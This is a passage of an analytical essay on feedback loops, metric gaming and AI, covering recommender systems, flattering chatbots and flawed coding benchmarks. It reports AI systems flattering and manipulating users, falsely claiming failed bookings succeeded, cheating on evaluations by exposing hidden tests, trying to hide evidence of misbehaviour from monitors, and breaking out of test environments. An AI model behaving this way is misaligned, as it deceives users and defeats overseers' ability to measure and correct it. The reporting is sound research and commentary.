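ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the population can move for each unit of change in the model. In the error formula, a high γ means that errors grow steeply as a model departs from the optimum, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1, and in this example it is one half. If viewing were 10 hours plus one and a half times the prediction, the forecasts would be 10, 25, 47.5 and so on, growing without limit.

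Forecasts can also alternate forever, as when drivers crowd onto a road forecast to be clear, then avoid it once the forecast changes to jammed. When predictions affect behavior this strongly, a single stable model may not exist or may be impractical to compute. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that methods that keep their cumulative error low can still achieve a form of stability, however the population responds.

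The stable point is also the best point in the viewing example, but the two differ for a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5). Retraining settles on a forecast of 75 per cent, which is exactly the true chance of heads. Yet a forecast of 83 per cent has a slightly smaller average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though the true chance is then only 77 per cent. The higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A system that takes account of its own influence can therefore reduce its error by making people more predictable, even if it then misjudges them slightly.

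The theory also covers gaming. In a simulation based on real credit data, Perdomo and colleagues let loan applicants alter details such as their number of credit lines, which made them look safer without making them more likely to repay. By contrast, an interest rate that drives a borrower into default changes the outcome itself.

Language models add another feedback loop because developers train them partly on text written by earlier models. A later review, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a proof that this kind of retraining converges if the share of generated text is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports similar stability results for language models. However, these results do not show that the people who read the text stay the same.

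### Whether recommender systems make people more predictable

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The forum post *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes this passage and asks whether anyone has shown it to be true.

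A feed full of extreme posts would be weak evidence that a recommender has an incentive to change its users. Such posts may attract clicks immediately, in which case a recommender without that incentive would choose them too. The incentive depends on how far into the future developers train the system to optimize. A *myopic* recommender is rewarded only for the user's next choice. A long-horizon recommender is also rewarded for later choices, including any it obtains by changing what the user likes. Companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on long-horizon recommenders.

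*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in a simulation that Russell helped to design. The simulation represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle. At each step, the recommender offered a selection of items, the user picked one, and the user's taste drifted towards the tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes.

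The long-horizon recommender drove users' tastes to one spot on the circle, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. The researchers then scored the items users chose against the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Score by tastes at the time | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
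|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender looks best in the first column, the only one a company would normally see. When the researchers also rewarded the system for serving the other two sets of tastes (last row), it did far better by those standards but lost about 30 per cent of the engagement. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but it might matter to a company that sells advertising.

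The simulation shows how Russell's mechanism could work but not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would have an incentive to shift preferences, and they acknowledge that nobody had measured how much such manipulation happens in practice. Their penalty also uses random recommendations as a stand-in for how preferences would develop naturally, so it can penalize changes that people may welcome, such as discovering chamber music through a recommender.

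### Experiments with people's feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement algorithm gives people what they say they want (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

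The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more overall (0.06) but liked its political choices less (−0.18), so engagement was a poor proxy for what they wanted from political posts. Stanford University (2026) describes a more recent study in which users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with, which moved their feeds away from their values.

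Asking users what they want is an imperfect remedy. When Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets each user had rated highest, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because the list had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a platform choosing from millions might find more civil ones.

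Their survey recorded reactions to single tweets, which may fade within minutes. To find lasting changes, researchers have to alter people's feeds and wait. Andrew Guess and colleagues did this with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 American election. They moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months and compared them with users who kept the normal one. The trials covered more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms, but the change had no significant effect on how they felt about the opposing party. Critics later noted that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, which may have made the normal feed milder than usual.

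A smaller experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension reordered their feeds for ten days, using a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Seeing more of these posts made people colder towards the other party, and seeing fewer made them warmer, by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

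This result is compatible with the Meta-funded research on Facebook and Instagram, although Science Media Centre Spain (2025) presents the two as contradictory. The X experiment changed the amount of one kind of post, whereas a chronological feed changes the whole mix of posts at once. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts but increased political and untrustworthy ones, and these changes could have offset each other.

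In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Germain Gauthier and colleagues found a change that seems harder to undo. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on some issues. Users who switched the other way did not move back, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Neither switch significantly changed feelings about the opposing party.

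In a two-month trial that Northwestern University (2026) describes, researchers compared an engagement feed and a chronological feed with one that gave less weight to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and participants still enjoyed the platform.

All these trials probably miss part of the effect. If an algorithm rewards anger, people who want an audience may learn to write angrier posts, and those posts will reach users with chronological feeds too. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people barely changes what millions of others write. The comparison group has also usually used the algorithm for years before the trial, and a few weeks without it may not reverse its influence.

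None of the trials tested Russell's claim directly, because none measured whether users became more predictable. A platform could test it by randomly assigning new users to a myopic or a long-horizon recommender. After a year, it could ask both groups to choose from the same neutral list and see whose choices a separate model predicted better. The shared list matters because a recommender can also improve its predictions by learning more about people who have not changed.

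### Chatbots that seek approval

Unlike a ranked list of posts, a chatbot can respond to one person's doubts. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models learned to encourage harmful habits in conversations resembling therapy, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to recognise them and treat everyone else properly. An average rating, or a spot check of ordinary conversations, could easily miss the manipulation. But another language model played the users, so the experiment did not measure how such a chatbot would affect people.

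Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) later supplied some of that evidence. They found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, people who received flattering replies became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those replies as better and trusted the model more. A company that trains its models on users' approval would therefore reinforce the flattery that changed those users. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users too much.

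Chatbots can also change political opinions when someone instructs them to. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Changing beliefs can also do good. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, people who had endorsed a conspiracy theory believed it about 20 per cent less after talking with a chatbot, and the effect lasted at least two months.

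Those two studies measured deliberate persuasion, which is closer to what the foresters did when they cleared mixed woodland to plant spruce. Flattery better shows how AI could reshape people, because it can change them without anyone intending it. Developers reward replies that users approve of, the model learns to flatter, and users become more certain of themselves. This change is harder to anticipate because it isn't part of anyone's plan.

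Such an algorithm is easier to test than the foresters' scheme, however. The foresters had to wait decades to compare one crop of trees with the next, whereas a company can assign users at random to different versions and measure some effects within weeks. To detect slower effects, it would have to keep a comparison group on a different system for years. To detect effects that spread from person to person, it would have to vary the system between whole towns or countries. Outsiders can run some of these experiments without the company's permission, as Piccardi and colleagues did with their browser extension, but only the company can vary how it trains the model.

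## What AI systems and their users do when a score is the goal

A chatbot that wins approval by flattering people is gaming a score, much as American officers in Vietnam did when they inflated body counts, but it doesn't need ambition or fear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives a model a prompt, rates its answers, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Promotion can work this way too. If an army promotes the officers who report the most enemy dead, its senior ranks will fill with officers who count generously, including some who never thought about their careers.

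### How a rare shortcut becomes a habit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model genuinely attempts a software repair 98 per cent of the time. Otherwise it takes a shortcut, writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers. Genuine attempts pass 40 per cent of the time, and the shortcut always passes. In a simplified version of training, each round scales how often the model uses an approach in proportion to that approach's pass rate. The odds of a shortcut then grow by a factor of 2.5 per round, and after five rounds the model takes it two-thirds of the time. The pass rate has risen from 41 to 80 per cent, but the share of attempts that produce a real repair has fallen from 39 to 13 per cent.

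A checker who fails every shortcut she detects can make genuine attempts the better choice without catching every shortcut. In the example, she has to catch more than 60 per cent, because the shortcut then passes less often than a genuine attempt. But if genuine attempts at a harder task pass only 5 per cent of the time, she has to catch more than 95 per cent. The veterans' hospital in Phoenix had a similar problem, because its doctors could not meet the waiting-time target. Gaming is therefore most likely on very hard tasks, where the work may also be hardest for people to check.

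### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It thought the ratings had probably made the flattery worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This early assessment did not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

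Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its word for this excessive agreeableness, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

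OpenAI gave too little weight to its testers' unease, which it had no figure for, much as McNamara reportedly erased the feelings of rural Vietnamese from his list. But the testers' warning was vague: some were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly identified sycophancy. Holding back every update that made a tester uneasy would also hold back some good ones, and OpenAI did not say how often such unease had proved right.

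The correction was much faster than in most of the historical cases. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could reverse the update because it still had the old model, whereas reversing a decision in Punjab would not refill an aquifer. Users could also see the flattery in their own conversations. Still, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' exposure could affect a great many people.

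OpenAI has since promised to block a release because of qualitative warnings, even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but this remedy is less convincing. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender changed its users' tastes more when it planned further ahead. Someone who has come to depend on flattery might also report being satisfied for years.

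### Cheating that spoiled a measurement

Programming tests depend less on taste than users' ratings do, but AI systems find shortcuts there too. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task ruled out. In one case the model submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

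METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
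| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting a cheat as a failure may underrate a model that could have done the task properly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Although METR had caught the cheating, it considered none of the three resulting figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in AI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

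METR thinks that how often a model cheats depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

Cheating can also harm people outside the test. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that the agents had been trying to get past a hacking evaluation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents, including some in which agents faked results or broke out of test environments. Nobody can calculate a rate from that count without knowing how many tasks such agents perform. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases.

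### Two benchmarks that developers abandoned

AI companies compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which passes if it satisfies tests the model cannot see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 and had three engineers check each problem. Companies came to use it as a standard measure of programming ability.

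By early 2026, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were at fault. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). One test required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so it rejected repairs that worked. OpenAI had picked hard problems, so this percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems make up 16 per cent of it, and a model that solved every problem except these would score about 84 per cent.

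Some models had also seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and it could reproduce at least one human-written fix from a short hint. Models from Anthropic and Google also recalled details of published fixes. The problems came from public software projects, which many companies use as training data, so scores could rise without anyone intending to cheat.

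OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It then also audited that benchmark, and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. A score of 80.3 per cent means passing 587 tasks, but even by the lower count only 531 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete repairs, and the model may have guessed or known what the tests for others required.

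OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It had a commercial interest in doing so, since its own programming system had done badly on the benchmark in rankings by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June 2026 for a different reason. Some models had copied the correct solution from a project's stored history. With a replacement test, OpenAI's system rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook a rival from Anthropic. Unlike New York precinct commanders, who could not opt out of CompStat, developers could abandon a benchmark they no longer trusted.

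### Companies that count tokens and code

Users of AI systems also game scores. In 2026 some technology companies had rankings of staff by how many *tokens* they used, the small units of text that a model processes. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes one that listed the top 250 users among Meta's more than 85,000 employees. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The employee who built the ranking took it down two days after the press reported it.

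Amazon employees told 404 Media that they had cheated on a similar ranking called KiroRank, one of them after complaints from managers about using AI too little. Amazon had said that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that several employees worried managers were watching anyway. Amazon closed the ranking on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald. Analysts at SemiAnalysis think accounts of such trouble at companies like Meta are overstated, and blame the trouble there on poor incentives that they did not find elsewhere. The press reports also rely heavily on anonymous employees, so they show that the gaming happened but not how common it was.

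A token count measures effort, which the American army in Vietnam also tended to mistake for progress. A count of finished work should be harder to pad, and one software company offers a good test of that. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the software that colleagues normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

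The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The researchers looked for signs of gaming and found little. Output hardly changed when the company announced the target, and rose only as each developer began to use AI and gained experience with it. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. This is weaker evidence than the timing, because AI makes it easy to write extra lines. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

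The company had given its engineers unlimited access to tools that made the target achievable, much as English hospitals received more money along with their waiting-time targets. But the count did not reflect a change in how the company checked its code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review expanded to cover 84 per cent. Human review helps make this count hard to pad, so the count became less trustworthy as it rose. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that obvious faults did not become more common but is little evidence of whether the code will be hard to maintain.

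More code also does not necessarily mean more software for people to use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools' estimated effect shrank at each later stage of production.

| Measure of output | Level with AI tools, relative to without |
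|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to people's work at the later stages, such as reviewing and testing, which AI does not easily replace. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If code *A* and human effort *H* matter equally at one stage (a simplification), that elasticity gives an output of

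Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Output is 1 when code and human effort are both 1. If code increases to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises only to 1.24, and even unlimited code could not raise it above 1.26.

Commits used to be a fair guide to how much software a team would release, because people had to do the work at every stage. That relationship broke down, without anyone cheating, when one stage came to need very little human effort. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an extremal effect. A manager who judged the tools by commits would greatly overrate them. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in three of four online stores, but no increase in the total use of new apps in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

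### When developers misjudged their own speed

Human judgement did better than the figures on GPT-4o, and engineers found more broken benchmark tasks than AI agents did. But people can be wrong about their own work. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which METR asked 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them faster, but timing the work showed that they took 19 per cent longer with it. People may be better at judging something in front of them, such as a conversation or a badly written test, than at estimating time saved over many hours.

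The slowdown finding is probably out of date. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18 per cent for developers from the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits, although both estimates were compatible with no change. Many developers now refuse to work without AI, and METR believes the gain could be much larger for the people and tasks missing from the study as a result. This refusal is an early form of uniformity, since it leaves researchers without a comparison group.

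### Tests that a model may recognise

Investigators of AI systems have some advantages over historians of the Vietnam War, who cannot rerun a battle under a different measure of success. OpenAI could run a model on the same problem 64 times, and METR could score one set of attempts in three ways because it had a record of them.

These advantages shrink if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. People do this too. For example, English emergency departments brought in extra staff while officials were measuring their waiting times. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of cases in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that this behaviour was so easy to see. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR might be more worried, because the model could have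 learned to avoid detection.

Penalising every sign of cheating could produce a model that cheats in ways its checkers miss, because training will strengthen the shortcuts they don't recognise. For this reason METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models on whether their written reasoning looks acceptable, which leaves that reasoning more useful as evidence. METR also credits OpenAI with monitoring how the models behave in ordinary work inside the company.

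Such records are valuable only if outsiders can examine them, as inspectors did with English police records. METR depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It also thinks that no test before release can establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

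## Whether language models can use the local knowledge that planners discarded

Managers who rank engineers by tokens or merged code cannot read everything their staff write, and tax officials once had a similar problem. If a treasury wanted to tax five million households according to their real circumstances, and a clerk needed half an hour to read each case, the reading would take 2.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,250 clerks. The clerks would also describe similar households in different words, so the minister could not add up their reports. A form with spaces for one owner and one acreage solved both problems by leaving out everyone else who used the land.

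A language model can read such a file in seconds, which largely solves the first problem but not the second. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reported in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that models could take in between a few hundred and a couple of thousand pages at once. A model that had to compare five million files would need to summarise them in stages, and each stage would discard some information.

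### Hayek's facts and Scott's skills

The best-known argument that a central authority could never use such detail is Hayek's (1945) case against a planned economy. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* argues that much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to a specific decision. A planner who relies on statistics must therefore leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

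That man still needs some information from elsewhere, and Hayek thought prices supplied it. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and manufacturers use less, though hardly any of them know why it rose.

Hayek and Scott meant different things by local knowledge, although Timothy Lee, in Cato Unbound's *Of Hayek and Rubber Tomatoes* (2010), placed Scott squarely in Hayek's tradition. Reamer (2024), in *Markets and Metis*, points out that the shipper in Hayek's example could easily say what he knows, while someone with Scott's métis, such as the skill of navigating one particular river, could not easily do so. Reamer adds that prices discard local detail too, as standard grades of goods do.

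A language model could read a shipper's message about a half-empty steamer without anyone first putting the information into a table. Hayek's objection that statistics leave out such knowledge is much weaker against a planner with such a model. But the shipper earns his living from what he knows and may prefer not to share it. Hayek wrote that such knowledge is useful only if its holder makes the decision or actively cooperates. A Soviet peasant who hid grain, for example, could have told planners about it but had strong reasons not to.

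### Reading interviews and conversations

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* borrows a distinction from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A *thin* description records behaviour in standard terms, and a *thick* one explains what the behaviour means to the people involved. A music service's description of its listeners, for example, is thin because it records which songs they skip but not whether they are working or having friends round.

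The paper proposes that a language model write a new classification scheme for each situation and then apply it, while trained people check a sample. In its example, the scheme scores social media posts from 0 to 3 for signs of rage. Scoring turns the rich description back into a number, which someone can then make into a target. The paper argues for a direction of research and does not test a system.

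For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a standard social survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's own about 69 per cent of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time, so the model did about 85 per cent as well as they did. When it had only a person's age, sex, race and political outlook instead of the transcript, it did 71 per cent as well.

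The interviews clearly contained much that the usual categories miss. But the survey offered fixed answers, so the test cannot show whether the model had learned anything the survey left out.

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *Science*, tested a system that drafts a group statement from people's written opinions on a political question, then revises it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The margin was modest, but the procedure let people correct the description of their own views, which official forms seldom allow.

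A model can also learn part of a skill from the written records of people who have it. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant trained on earlier conversations. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. A good agent may be unable to explain how she calms an angry customer, but a model can learn much of it from her written replies. It has no such record of how a cook tells by touch when dough is ready.

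### Who would use the knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that AI will tend to centralize decisions. They model a headquarters and several local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. They ask who should own the cafés, since ownership gives people a reason to invest effort. If only the manager can know the neighbourhood's tastes, she should own her café, because headquarters cannot use the café well without her. Once AI can record her knowledge and pass it on, headquarters can own the café and coordinate it with the others.

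Suppose there are *N* similar cafés and headquarters can process information about *K* of them. In the model, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

λ is the factor by which running the cafés together multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the share of that value a manager could obtain without headquarters. With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ must be above 12 if headquarters can process ten of them, but only above 1.2 if it can process all 100.

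Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from older technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that such trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They also expect people on the spot to keep some advantages, for example in rare cases and physical skills, though they think these advantages will matter less over time. Their model leaves out the possibility that headquarters makes the same mistake in every shop.

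The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move outwards from the centre. Restaurant chains have marketing and supply expertise at their headquarters, but an independent owner with AI could forecast demand without joining a chain. He thinks this depends on many people having access to AI, which competition between models would encourage. This is plausible for restaurants but less so for benefit agencies, where decisions stay at the centre because of the law, not because claimants lack expertise.

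Better information would also make an authority more powerful. Scott describes the premodern state as partially blind, and this blindness gave its subjects some protection. If Soviet officials had been able to read every letter from a starving village, they would have had better evidence of how little grain remained, but also of who had hidden some. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* warns that a state could use automated reading to do the work of Orwell's spies and informants.

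### Losses that are harder to see

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare these models to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press. All of them let people use what many others know, and they often do so by condensing it. On this view, a language model is still a summary, though a much richer one than a tax form.

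Such a summary is likely to be weakest on things that people rarely write down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research showing that language models have trouble learning facts that are rare in their training text. A model asked about the soil in a valley that nobody has described may give advice that suits better-documented valleys. An agency that wanted the local farmers' knowledge could interview them, as Park and colleagues interviewed Americans.

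People may also stop acquiring local knowledge. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains that people who learn about their own situation usually pick up general knowledge too, and so add to what everyone knows. In the mathematical model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), good personal advice from AI gives people less reason to learn for themselves. If the advice is accurate enough and people respond strongly to it, general knowledge eventually disappears, so more accurate advice can leave people worse off.

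This result is theoretical, and nobody has observed such a collapse. But the support agents' assistant has a similar weakness, because it learned from skilled people. If new agents rely on it and never become as skilled, later versions will have less to learn from.

Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade are more worried about whether people can see how a system classifies them. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), they use *high-tech modernism* to mean organising social, economic and political life with machine learning. They agree that machine learning discards much less information than a traditional bureaucracy. It can sort people into narrow groups and change the groups as people's behaviour changes.

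Their example is American lending. Lenders once refused to lend in certain neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black, a pattern visible on a map. Later they scored each borrower separately, and machine learning now lets them use signals as weak as the average charge of a person's phone battery. Someone who is refused a loan partly because of such a signal is unlikely to find out, or to find others in the same position.

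### Shared errors and similar answers

Organisations that use the same model share its mistakes. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that firms can hire worse employees when they adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own recruiter.

In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, who are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. The algorithm ranks all three correctly 80 per cent of the time and otherwise reverses the order. Each firm's recruiter is right only 70 per cent of the time, but the recruiters make their mistakes independently. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

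| This firm uses | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its recruiter | 5.13 | 4.82 |
| The algorithm | 5.82 | 5.00 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both use it they average 5.00, less than the 5.13 they would average with their own recruiters. The algorithm is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and then neither firm hires the best applicant. With recruiters, that would happen only when both were wrong, which is 9 per cent of the time.

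In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same individuals. Building systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted the model.

Switching to another company's model may not help much. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among three wrong answers would produce agreement a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably show some of this agreement too. But the more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

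Models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main groups, one about rivers and one about weavers.

This similarity can spread to people's own work. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans' and removed some of its cultural detail. In a 2026 *Nature* paper on 41 million scientific articles, Qianyue Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but that AI narrowed the range of topics studied by nearly 5 per cent. Their data include older kinds of AI, so language models cannot account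 for all of these effects.

### What personalization changes

A personalized assistant could use a writer's location to suggest a local festival instead of Christmas. Answers would then vary more between users, and fewer users would have to fit a description of the average person. However, the answers would still depend on the same training data and on whatever the company rewards. Farrell and Fourcade note that Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand groups, but that a platform's owner still decides what its algorithms should maximise.

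Personalizing a model does not make its judgements independent of each other either. If several employers use a hiring model that underrates people who have taken time off to care for a parent, those people will be at a disadvantage with all of them, even if each employer tells the model to look for different skills. A recruiter who has not seen the model's score is more likely to notice these applicants.

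In the example with two firms, the combined result is highest, at 10.64, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other keeps its recruiter. It is 10.26 when both keep their recruiters and 10.00 when both use the algorithm. But the firm that keeps its recruiter does worse than its rival and would gain by switching, so this mix is unlikely to last unless someone pays for it or requires it.
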